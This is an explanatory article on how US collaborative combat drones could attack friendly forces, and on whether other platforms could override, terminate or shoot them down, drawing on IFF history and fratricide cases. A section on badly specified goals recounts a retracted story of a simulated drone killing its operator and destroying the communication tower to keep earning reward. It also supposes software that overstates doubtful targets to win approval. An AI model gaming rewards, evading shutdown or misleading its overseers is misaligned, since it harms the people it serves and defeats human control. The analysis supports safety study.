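# Uncrewed combat aircraft that attack their own side, and whether other platforms should override or destroy them

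## The scenario and the aircraft it concerns

An uncrewed combat aircraft is an armed aircraft with no one on board, flown by software, a remote operator, or both. A ground crew flies the older kind over a radio link, while the newer kind uses onboard software to fly a task set by a person. The US Air Force has ordered two jet designs of the newer kind under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which are meant to fly missions with crewed fighters. Both designs fired missiles in tests in 2026.

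An aircraft that can find a target and launch a missile at it could, in principle, attack its own side. In this scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft begins to attack friendly forces, meaning the people, vehicles, ships and aircraft of its own side and its allies. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded reply when it receives a coded radio signal, still replies correctly, so nearby displays show the aircraft as friendly. Another platform, such as a fighter, warship, missile battery or second uncrewed aircraft, is close enough to intervene.

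The problem becomes easier or disappears if any of these conditions is missing. An unarmed aircraft can still collide with something, but it cannot attack from a distance. If the aircraft stopped replying to IFF, the people nearby would have a reason to look more closely. If nobody is in range, nobody else has a decision to make. The scenario does not specify a cause. A software fault, a mistaken order or an intruder on the radio link could each produce it.

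The scenario raises three separate questions: how anyone knows that the attack is real, what can physically stop the aircraft, and who has the authority to stop it. For example, a fighter pilot may be sure that the attack is real but have no way to stop it. A missile crew may be able to shoot the aircraft down but lack permission to fire, and the commander who could give permission may not hear about the attack until the aircraft's first missile has hit.

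### The aircraft in late 2026

General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October. *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) quotes an Anduril vice president as saying there was "no operator with a stick and throttle" behind the scenes. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft and dropped the prototype marker "Y" from the names of the production versions, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The test flights still use the prototypes, and most accounts keep the older names for them.

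The Air Force expects to buy more than 150 CCA by the end of the decade and wants about 1,000 in the long run. It has since set a goal of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). None is in service yet. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) puts the start of service at around the end of the decade.

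The Air Force buys airframes and mission autonomy software under separate contracts, according to Airforce Technology's *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software*. The aircraft's flight control system keeps it stable and moves its control surfaces. The mission autonomy software sits above that system and turns an order such as "patrol this area" into headings, speeds and manoeuvres. The two layers connect through a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which lets the Air Force run one company's software on another company's jet.

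Companies have already flown one firm's mission software on another firm's aircraft. General Atomics connected mission software from Collins Aerospace to the flight control system of its YFQ-42A (Taylor, *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*). Someone at a ground console switched the autonomy on, and an operator sent mission-level commands during a flight of more than four hours. In February 2026, Shield AI flew its Hivemind software on Anduril's YFQ-44A (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). Six companies hold places in the software pool, three of them are in the first round of head-to-head competition, and the Air Force plans to name a primary supplier by summer 2027. Nobody yet knows which software will fly most of the first operational CCA, so any claim about how that software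 will behave is provisional.

An aircraft can attack a friendly tanker while its flight controls hold it steady and its IFF equipment replies, because the fault may lie entirely in the mission software, the separate layer that chooses where to go. A check of the aircraft's mechanical health would then find nothing wrong. A command that reached the flight control system without passing through the mission software might still turn the aircraft away, but the existence of two layers does not prove that such a path exists.

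All CCA variants share an autonomy core, according to a test pilot who wrote in War on the Rocks about flying with the software. A defect in that core would therefore also be present in a neighbouring CCA, which is one of the platforms that might have to intervene.

Control from another aircraft is very new. Crewed fighters flew beside both prototypes in the summer of 2026 but did not control them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In early October, an F-22 pilot took control of a single YFQ-44A by issuing broad tactical directives, which its onboard software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not identify the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The flight is good evidence that a fighter pilot can direct a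 CCA that is working properly, but nothing published about it addresses whether a pilot could regain control of a malfunctioning one.

CCA have also begun to fly in groups. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind had flown several together for the first time and had them carry out tactics against air targets beyond visual range. The flight took place on 26 October, and Shield AI did not disclose the number or models of the aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time*. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Nevada to Florida in early December for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft.

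### What the software does and what people decide

The Air Force says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), a release carried by DVIDS, the US military's media service. Under this policy, a human operator decides whether to release a weapon and keeps command of the aircraft "at all times".

A CCA fired a missile for the first time in July 2026, when a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a simulated target. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, that the missile was inert. According to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*, Anduril's software searched for the target, locked on and computed the intercept, then a person on the ground gave the order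 to fire and the computer released the missile. New Atlas also called the missile live, so its account needs some caution, but its description of what the software and the person did is consistent with the official release. In that release, the general in charge of the programme said the aircraft can run the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The YFQ-42 made its first shot in November, from an internal weapons bay, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

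People therefore keep the decision to fire, but it is less clear whether they also choose the target. The test pilot in War on the Rocks imagines software that one day controls the whole flight from engine start to landing, "except for target selection and weapon employment". In the July test, however, according to the account above, software found the target and locked on to it before anyone gave an order. A person who approves such a target is still choosing, in a sense, but the choice depends on the information on the screen. If the same software supplies that information and has mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the operator may approve the attack in good faith.

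The official rule has two further limits. It establishes who is supposed to decide, but the release does not describe the mechanism that would keep a missile on the aircraft if the software or the link failed. Command "at all times" also requires a working radio connection, which an enemy will try hard to break. The rule still helps, because a CCA that waits for a human order before every shot is much less likely to produce the scenario than one that does not. But engineers have to ensure that the aircraft follows the rule in every state, including after a failure.

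### Who is involved in one sortie

Suppose an F-22 and two CCA patrol a stretch of sea. A tanker circles behind them, and a friendly destroyer armed with air defence missiles sails below.

The ground operator sits at a console, as in the tests, and can switch on the autonomy, send tasks and order a weapon release. The operator may also hand the aircraft to the pilot of the F-22. The controller is whoever has the authority to command the aircraft at a given moment, and that person can change during a flight. Trevithick reported that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass control of these aircraft to one another during operations. In an emergency, somebody may therefore first have to establish who the controller is.

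The F-22 pilot directs the CCA in broad terms while flying a fighter and watching for the enemy. That already busy pilot may be the nearest human witness if a CCA goes wrong. Planners have discussed three to eight CCA for each crewed fighter. Speaking of ordinary operations, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said in December 2026 that the "massive cognitive load" on operators was already overwhelming them.

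An air battle manager follows the wider picture from radar, other sensors and intelligence, and tells several pilots where to fly. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* describes battle managers on the ground, though others work aboard radar aircraft. Battle managers direct people, and to command a CCA they would need a control station and the authority to use it. The Air Force and Navy have tested software called Starsage that gave pilots some of the information a battle manager would normally provide, while a human battle manager monitored.

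The air defence commander ranks above all of them and is responsible for defending the area against air attack. In US practice, this commander decides how far down the chain of command to delegate engagement authority, the right to order or permit a weapon to be fired at a given target. The destroyer's crew has the missiles but works within those limits.

Now one of the CCA turns towards the tanker. The F-22 pilot sees a turn that nobody ordered, which may be a fault or a sensible response to something the pilot has not noticed. The battle manager and the destroyer's crew see one friendly symbol closing on another, which happens every time an aircraft comes in to refuel. The air defence commander knows only what the others have passed on. None of them is being negligent, but the tanker may have very little time.

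### The four possible responses

The people in the chain can wait, leaving the CCA alone while they watch it, question its controller and move other aircraft out of its way. Waiting has almost no downside if the odd turn was harmless, but it may lead to the loss of the tanker and its crew if the turn was the start of an attack.

One option is to override the aircraft, which means sending a command from outside that replaces what it is doing and leaves it flying. The test pilot in War on the Rocks described a real case. On the first live flight of the autonomy core in one of these aircraft, the software had to hold a set height and speed and work out which way to turn to stay inside a marked area, but it turned the aircraft the wrong way. The pilot sent the aircraft onto a heading planned beforehand to reduce the chance of a collision. That override worked under controlled conditions, with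 a specialist on call and a pilot whose job that day was to watch for such errors. In combat, the link may be jammed, the person watching may be busy, and the part of the aircraft that has failed may be the part that receives commands.

They can terminate the flight, which means deliberately ending it with onboard equipment triggered by a command or a preset rule. The aircraft is lost and comes down on whatever is beneath it. Less of the aircraft has to be working for termination than for an override, because the mission software can be badly broken as long as the termination equipment works.

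Another platform can also shoot the aircraft down. This has the advantage of needing no cooperation from the target, but it requires a weapon in range, a reliable track and someone with engagement authority who is prepared to fire at an aircraft that still identifies itself as friendly. It is also irreversible. A mistaken shot destroys a working combat aircraft and sends a live missile through airspace where friendly crews are flying, whereas a mistaken override wastes a few minutes of a patrol.

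### Evidence from partial cases

None of the CCA flights described in these accounts involved an attack on friendly forces. The closest incident was the wrong turn, which involved no weapon. This is weak reassurance, because the flights are few and the two missile shots took place over test ranges in the Mojave Desert. It also does not show whether an armed aircraft from another country's programme has ever attacked its own side while replying correctly to IFF.

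The evidence on the three questions therefore has to come from cases that match only part of the scenario. Air forces have shot down their own uncrewed aircraft after losing control of them, and these cases help show what can stop such an aircraft and who gives the order. Crews have also shot down friendly aircraft that they mistook for enemies. These cases of fratricide, an attack that hits one's own side, show how people decide to fire when they have little time. They need careful handling because the crews made the opposite error, treating a harmless aircraft as hostile. In the scenario, the aircraft is dangerous, but its correct IFF reply gives everyone nearby a reason to hold fire.

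## Why an aircraft might attack its own side

Whether an override, a termination command or a missile can stop an attacking aircraft depends largely on why it is attacking. If the CCA closing on the tanker has mistaken it for an enemy bomber, but its radio and flight controls are working, a single order to turn away would probably end the attack. If an enemy has taken over the radio link, the same order may never reach the aircraft, or the aircraft may ignore it.

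Four kinds of problem could cause an uncrewed aircraft to attack its own side. Its hardware or software could fail. A working aircraft could misidentify a friend as an enemy. An enemy could capture the aircraft or feed it false information. Or the software could pursue a goal that its designers specified badly. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a handbook for the people who buy and build such systems, includes all four as hazards.

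In a fifth case, the aircraft is doing something sensible that its operator did not expect, which on a display can look like the start of an attack. Search (2026) calls such behaviour "both correct and unexpected" in *A Rulebook for Surprises*. Major Greg Search is the test pilot who corrected the wrong turn on the autonomy core's first live flight.

The table compares how the aircraft would behave in each case and which response could work. It lists capture and deception separately because they differ in whether the aircraft still obeys its controller. The entries are inferences from the general design of these aircraft.

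| Cause | Flies normally? | Obeys its controller? | Answers IFF correctly? | Response that could work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware or software fault | Yes, if the fault is in the mission software; often not, if it is in the flight controls | Perhaps; the fault may affect the radio or the software that carries out orders | Yes, unless the fault reaches the IFF equipment | Override if commands still get through; otherwise termination or destruction |
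| Friend mistaken for an enemy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refusing permission to fire, or an override |
| Capture by an enemy | Yes | No | Yes, unless the enemy switches it off | Termination over a channel the enemy does not control; otherwise destruction |
| Deception by an enemy | Yes, though perhaps in the wrong place | Yes | Yes | Override |
| Badly specified goal | Yes | Perhaps not, if training rewarded results that orders prevent | Yes | Override may work; termination equipment beyond the software's reach is a better bet; otherwise destruction |
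| Correct but unexpected behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Waiting and asking the controller; an override costs little |

The IFF column hardly varies, so a correct reply is almost no help in identifying the cause. Mistaken identity and harmless surprise are the most awkward to tell apart, because in both the aircraft flies well, obeys orders and identifies itself correctly. Yet mistaken identity calls for an immediate order to stop, while harmless surprise calls for patience.

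### A fault

Most faults would never make an aircraft attack its own side. To attack, an aircraft has to find a target, fly into range and release a weapon, and a random failure is more likely to interrupt that sequence than to complete it. General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, without injuries. The company traced the accident to how the autopilot calculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president attributes the glitch to a newly designed autopilot. The fault was serious, but it affected how the aircraft flew and did not involve targeting.

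In an armed CCA, the main concern would be a fault in the software that sorts and selects targets. For example, if an update put a friendly aircraft on the list of hostile ones, the CCA could attack it even if every later step worked as designed.

A weapon can also fire when no person or system has chosen a target. The Department of Defense guide lists inadvertent firing separately from firing at unintended targets. The distinction matters because an accidental shot is usually over before anyone can respond. A South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers this way in 2007.

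Eight GDF-005 guns, each with two 35 mm barrels, stood in a row 20 metres apart at the Lohatla training centre on 12 October. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage and that technicians repaired it while the others went on firing (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung fully left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds along the row. Nine people died and 15 were injured.

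Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota said it lasted one-eighth of a second, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). A single barrel would have to fire at least 7,200 rounds a minute to do that, which is hard to believe. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. On either account, the soldiers in the line had almost no time to act.

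According to Lekota, the crews had set the guns to manual that day, which meant aiming at a target on the ground and then clamping the barrel in place. Computerised limits on the barrel's movement apply only in the gun's other mode, electric. His account contradicts much of the early reporting, which suggested something closer to a robot out of control. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun that emptied its magazines while an officer tried to stop it, and ITWeb reported that the defence force was looking into a possible software glitch.

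Semono reported in *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (2008) that a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it.

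The board and the police also ruled out negligence. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disagreed. He told Engelbrecht that, based on the information he had, the gun's end-stops were not in place. These are physical barriers that keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc, and Young said they would also have cut the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems.

Young's claim is compatible with the board's mechanical finding. A broken part could explain why the gun swung, and missing end-stops could explain why it kept going. The two accounts differ on whether someone should have prevented the deaths. Outsiders had little chance of settling this because the military withheld the full findings. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, a later minister confirmed that the report was complete but said that, because it was sensitive, the chief of the defence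 force would brief her personally if she asked.

The Lohatla accident only partly resembles the scenario. The gun hit its own side without orders, but no software was choosing targets, and the burst ended without anyone having to intervene. The most relevant detail is that a fifth of the fleet had sheared pins, because neighbouring CCA could also share a defect.

### A friend mistaken for an enemy

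An aircraft whose parts all pass their tests can still make a mistaken-identity attack if its software misclassifies a friendly aircraft. One possible cause, according to the US Department of Defense guide, is that data from a real mission differ from the training data. Software trained to recognise aircraft from clean, simulated radar returns may do badly when the returns are weak, the angle is unusual or an enemy is jamming.

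Under the guide, designers should "minimize the potential" for firing on friendly forces, a goal that allows for some remaining risk. Autonomous software should also engage only targets that an authorised person has defined beforehand. This rule cannot help much if a person has approved attacks on a type of enemy bomber and the software has misclassified the tanker as one.

Human permission to fire is the other main protection, but it can fail, as it did on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri in 1996. During RIMPAC, a multinational naval exercise in the Pacific, a US Navy A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target past the ship so that the crew could practise with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence against missiles and aircraft. The crew was supposed to identify the aircraft first and then find and shoot at the target behind it. Instead the gun locked on to the aircraft and shot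 it down, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up.

On the first day, a Japanese official suggested that a mechanical problem might have caused Japan's accidental downing of a U.S. Navy plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996). Japan's investigators later found instead that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake, according to the newspaper's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996).

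The margin for that error is uncertain because the two countries' accounts of the tow length differ widely. TWZ reports that US officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At the aircraft's reported speed of 340 knots, the target would have passed any given point more than 20 seconds after the aircraft by the American figure, or about half a second after it by the Japanese one.

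The Yugiri incident is a closer match than the Lohatla gun. A working automated weapon attacked a friendly aircraft. The crew knew from the exercise plan that the aircraft was there, but they were wrong about which object the gun had locked on to. A CCA operator could follow the rule that a person must approve every shot and still make the same kind of error, by approving a shot at an enemy aircraft while the missile's guidance is following a friendly one.

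The Yugiri's crew, however, controlled the gun directly and could stop firing as soon as they understood what was happening, whereas a missile from a CCA may be impossible to stop after launch. Refusing permission to fire is therefore much more useful than an override that arrives a few seconds too late.

### Capture and deception

An enemy can take control of an aircraft by sending it commands that it accepts as genuine. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018), a US Army briefing on the draft Defense Department guide, lists "enemy jamming or taking control" among the usual safety concerns for military uncrewed systems. Under the published guide, such systems should carry out valid commands only from authorised controllers.

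That requirement works only as well as the aircraft can recognise a valid command. If the enemy has stolen the right codes or got into the ground station, a false order may pass every check. The real controller would see an aircraft that flies well but no longer responds to commands, which a radio fault could also cause. The guide also mentions unauthorised orders from other autonomous systems. If CCA pass tasks to one another, an enemy that compromises one aircraft might therefore misdirect the rest without breaking into each of them.

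An enemy could deceive the aircraft without controlling its radio link. It might send false navigation signals, so that the aircraft misjudges its position and treats a friendly patrol area as enemy airspace, or it might imitate the radar signature of a threat where friendly forces are operating. The aircraft would still obey its controller, who could call it off if they had another source of information. A controller who relied on the aircraft's sensors would see the same false picture.

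An aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder can keep replying correctly even while the aircraft attacks its own side. A captured aircraft still has its original transponder, and an enemy who wanted to get close to a tanker would have good reason to leave it on.

### A badly specified goal

The best-known story about software turning against its own side to achieve its goal describes events that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. Defence Connect quoted him as saying that the Air Force had trained a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator approving each attack. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, and when the operator refused permission for some attacks, it killed the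 operator. After the trainers took points away for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

The Air Force denied that any such test took place, and Hamilton withdrew the claim the next day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. He said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the Society, whose correction appears in PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*. A longer copy of the correction, in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023), adds that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated. The story is therefore not evidence that a drone has ever behaved this way, and it can only be judged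 as an argument.

The argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains software by giving it points for results and strengthening whatever behaviour earned them. According to the Society's original summary, reproduced by Willison (2023), the drone had been "reinforced" in training to prefer destroying missile sites.

Suppose a drone finds ten sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys, but its operator refuses permission to attack three of them. If the drone obeys, it scores 70. If it kills the operator and then destroys all ten sites, it scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator would reduce that score to 50, so obeying would score higher. But the drone could still score 100 by destroying the tower that transmits the operator's orders, if there is no penalty for that. The designers could add one, but they would also have to identify everything else that carries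 the orders.

The software's designers wanted it to destroy only the sites a person had approved, but they gave it points for destroying any site. That scoring can reward the software for attacking its own side, even if it has no hostility towards the operator. It can also reward resisting an attempt to switch the software off. The US Department of Defense guide calls the wider problem "perverse instantiation", which it describes as an autonomous system causing unintended harm to complete its mission.

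In Hamilton's story, the drone needs the operator's approval to fire, yet it later benefits from silencing the operator. That makes sense only if the drone may fire when it receives no answer. If it cannot fire without approval, killing the operator or cutting the link earns it no points. The Air Force's rule that a person must order each CCA weapon release would remove this particular incentive, as long as the aircraft cannot bypass the rule.

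A milder form of the problem would remain. If the software earns points for destroyed targets and needs approval for each one, training may favour behaviour that gets more approvals, which could include presenting doubtful targets as certain. An operator might then approve an attack on a friendly aircraft without seeing any sign of disobedience.

The software would also have to discover the trick during training. If the simulator contains only missile sites and terrain, there is no operator or tower to attack, so the software cannot learn that attacking them increases its reward. It is hard to judge how far this applies to CCA, because Search describes the software's behaviour as the output of a trained model but does not explain what its training rewarded.

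### Surprises that are not faults

A conventional autopilot follows rules written by its programmers, so a pilot who sees it do something unplanned can reasonably assume a malfunction. Search argues that pilots should not assume the same of newer software, which he calls an agent, because it is meant to find solutions its operator may not have thought of. In his example, one corner of a patrol area is closed off. A human pilot would barely change the route, but an agent might stop following the boundary and cut across the area to cover more ground. On a display, the aircraft would appear to have left its expected path for no obvious reason, though it may be searching better than before.

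He therefore thinks operators should "expect surprises and judge them on their merits". He wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising agents of any type, with guidance on how likely an agent is to behave in a certain way under given conditions. Without one, he expects operators under stress to reject anything they do not understand, so the Air Force would have trained them to suppress the improvisation it had paid for.

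Search argues that surprise alone does not show whether an agent is right or wrong. His own flight is an awkward example, because the wrong turn was an error in a task that he says would be easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot. He does not claim that agents are usually right when they surprise people, and he warns that even a very well-trained one will make errors if its latest software update contains a bug. His argument seems correct, but it leaves open what an operator should do while still unsure.

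The US Department of Defense safety guide advises treating an uncrewed system as unsafe until people can verify that it is in a safe state. The version in Fornoff's briefing required an operator who noticed "undesired or unsafe behavior" to take full control. The published guide calls only for the operator to be able to do so, "as appropriate and feasible". That change gives operators more of the freedom that Search wants for them, but it also leaves them to make a judgement that he says nobody has taught them to make.

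Making that judgement takes time. Search gives the hypothetical example of a fighter pilot, racing to intercept an enemy, who can send a command to an accompanying aircraft only once every five minutes. At an illustrative speed of 500 knots, an aircraft covers more than 40 nautical miles in that time. A pilot who waits may not get another chance to act before the aircraft reaches the tanker.

People can also be too slow to stop a mistake when the platform making it has a full crew. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which everyone around it knew was friendly, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw what was coming too late to use "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. Janes reported that the investigation blamed, among other things, a lack of "forceful backup" on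 the cruiser, which roughly means that people did not challenge a bad decision strongly enough.

The case for tolerating odd behaviour because search may have found a good manoeuvre is strongest when the aircraft is only manoeuvring. If a CCA makes an odd turn a hundred miles from anyone, its operator has time to find out whether the turn was clever. If the CCA is within missile range of a tanker, the operator would do better to order it away at once and accept that this will occasionally interrupt a good manoeuvre.

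## What a correct friend-or-foe reply proves

Every display near the tanker correctly shows the approaching CCA as friendly, because it belongs to the side it is attacking. IFF equipment cannot detect that the aircraft's behaviour has changed.

### How the exchange works

Radar created the need for IFF. It let operators find aircraft at night and through cloud, but a friendly bomber's echo looked much like a hostile one's. In 1937 the British fitted a few aircraft with a long wire antenna and switched it on and off in a regular pattern, which made the echo grow and shrink. This worked for a single aircraft, but according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), part of a study for the US Congress, the patterns from a group would have run together. Engineers then turned to the transponder, a radio that automatically answers a signal.

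The study describes the Mark XII, the IFF system that US ships and aircraft used at the time. Its encrypted mode, Mode 4, works in five steps:

1. A ship or aircraft detects a target on radar. Its interrogator, with an antenna pointing the same way as the radar's, sends a query at 1,030 megahertz.
2. The query opens with four pulses that synchronise the timing, followed by up to 32 pulses of encrypted information.
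3. The target's transponder checks the encrypted part. It ignores an invalid query, so an enemy cannot easily trick friendly aircraft into revealing themselves.
4. If the query is valid, the transponder sends three pulses in all directions at 1,090 megahertz. It can start them after any of 16 different delays.
5. The interrogator compares the reply with the one it expects and uses the direction of the beam to work out which target sent it. A friendly mark then appears on the operator's radar screen.

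If only one of the 16 delays is correct, a blind guess succeeds one time in 16, and four correct guesses in a row happen about once in 65,000 tries. Recording real signals was more practical than guessing. An enemy could rebroadcast a recorded query to make friendly aircraft reveal their positions, or a recorded reply to pass as a friend. Crews changed the codes regularly, but they had to work from printed keys and set the values in the transponder mechanically.

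Mode 5, the newer mode, has stronger encryption and ties each exchange to the time of day, so a recorded signal soon becomes useless. The 1993 study describes similar ideas in the Mark XV, a replacement that the United States cancelled in 1990. The Mark XV would have changed codes simultaneously on thousands of platforms, as often as once a second, and spread each pulse over a wide band of frequencies to make it harder to intercept or jam.

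These improvements keep enemies from passing as friends, but they don't help against a CCA that attacks its own side, because its transponder is genuine and its key is current.

### What a valid reply establishes

A valid reply shows that a working transponder in the direction of the radar beam holds the current key. The crew infers that the aircraft belongs to its own side, which is usually a safe inference because an enemy should not have the key.

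A correct reply does not show who is commanding the aircraft, what it is about to do or whether its mission software is working properly. A captured or malfunctioning uncrewed combat aircraft sends the same reply as one on a routine patrol.

Other ways of identifying aircraft have the same limitation. Radar can identify some jet engines because their spinning blades slightly shift the frequency of the echo. A destroyer's crew using this technique on the CCA could at best confirm that it was a CCA.

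*Avoiding Fratricide* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), an earlier chapter of the same study, distinguishes two identification errors: mistaking a friend for an enemy and an enemy for a friend. The destroyer's crew makes neither error, because it has correctly identified the CCA as friendly, but the CCA is still dangerous.

Silence is much weaker evidence than a reply. A target that does not answer may be an enemy, a neutral aircraft or a friend with a broken transponder, so the study concludes that question-and-answer systems only really identify friends. Some friends also stay silent by choice. Several experienced pilots told the study's researchers that they had switched off their IFF on entering enemy airspace during the Vietnam War because they feared that replying to a query would reveal them.

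An aircraft that does not reply is therefore only an unknown. A valid reply would protect it, but without one, its treatment depends on what the defenders are protecting. According to the study, the US Navy assumed during hostilities that an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it could prove otherwise, because a single attacker could disable the ship. Pilots defending a large area assumed that an unknown might be friendly until they had evidence against it, since other defenders further back would get another chance to stop it.

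### The failures behind the rule

Armed forces have good reasons to spare aircraft that reply correctly. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War. Modern missiles can reach targets far too distant to recognise by eye, and the first shot is often fatal. When one side dominates the sky, as the United States usually has, an unidentified aircraft is also likely to be friendly.

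Several shootdowns since then have strengthened the case. In April 1994 two US F-15s destroyed two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. *Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014) summarises the official report. The helicopters were using the wrong Mode 1 code for the area (Mode 1 is an unencrypted military mode). A Mode 4 query worked once, but later queries from both fighters failed for unknown reasons. The lead pilot flew past for a closer look and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-made helicopters that Iraq flew. A Black Hawk with external fuel tanks looks rather like a Hind carrying weapons pods.

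The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs fighters, knew the helicopters were in the area but did not tell the F-15 pilots or label the contacts as friendly. The official report found that procedures for including helicopters in daily operations were unclear and that the AWACS mission crew commander was not properly qualified. Trsek, a former F-15 pilot, thinks a single Mode 4 reply would make most pilots hesitate. If the rules had required the pilots to treat that one reply as decisive, the people in the helicopters would probably have lived. But the same rule would also protect a rogue CCA, because it answers every time.

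In March 2003 a US Patriot air defence missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), the battery had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence. The US investigators concluded that the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. A Royal Air Force inquiry also criticised the Patriot's rules of engagement, its criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles and the battery crew's training. It found that the battery crew lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace.

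Shukla argues that a deliberate pause could have given the Patriot crew time to classify the Tornado correctly. This is good advice when the target is a friendly jet returning home, but a crew that pauses while a CCA closes on a tanker may lose the tanker. According to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), a Patriot also shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, killing its pilot.

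An identification failure can originate in the interrogating ship, as it did when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier in December 2024. Every unit involved had Mode 5, but the cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, sometimes displaying stale information and sometimes showing no Mode 5 replies, according to the investigation quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Shukla reports that the ship's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the incident. In the last five hours before the shootdown, the IFF failed and needed resetting five times, and nobody reported this up the chain of command.

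The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. Air Force Times reported that the ship had the two jets tagged as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the carrier group and weak backup on the cruiser in its official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Despite the faulty equipment, the investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him.

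The cause of the most recent case is still unclear. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, and all six aviators survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter and reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible. New Lines Magazine, however, described a general consensus that a Patriot missile was to blame.

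*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) notes that both the F/A-18 and the F-15E carry IFF. Either three transponders failed to reply, which seems unlikely, or something went wrong on the Kuwaiti side, or nobody checked. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reported that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses. The data establish whose jets were lost but don't explain why identification failed. No official finding on the IFF appears to be public.

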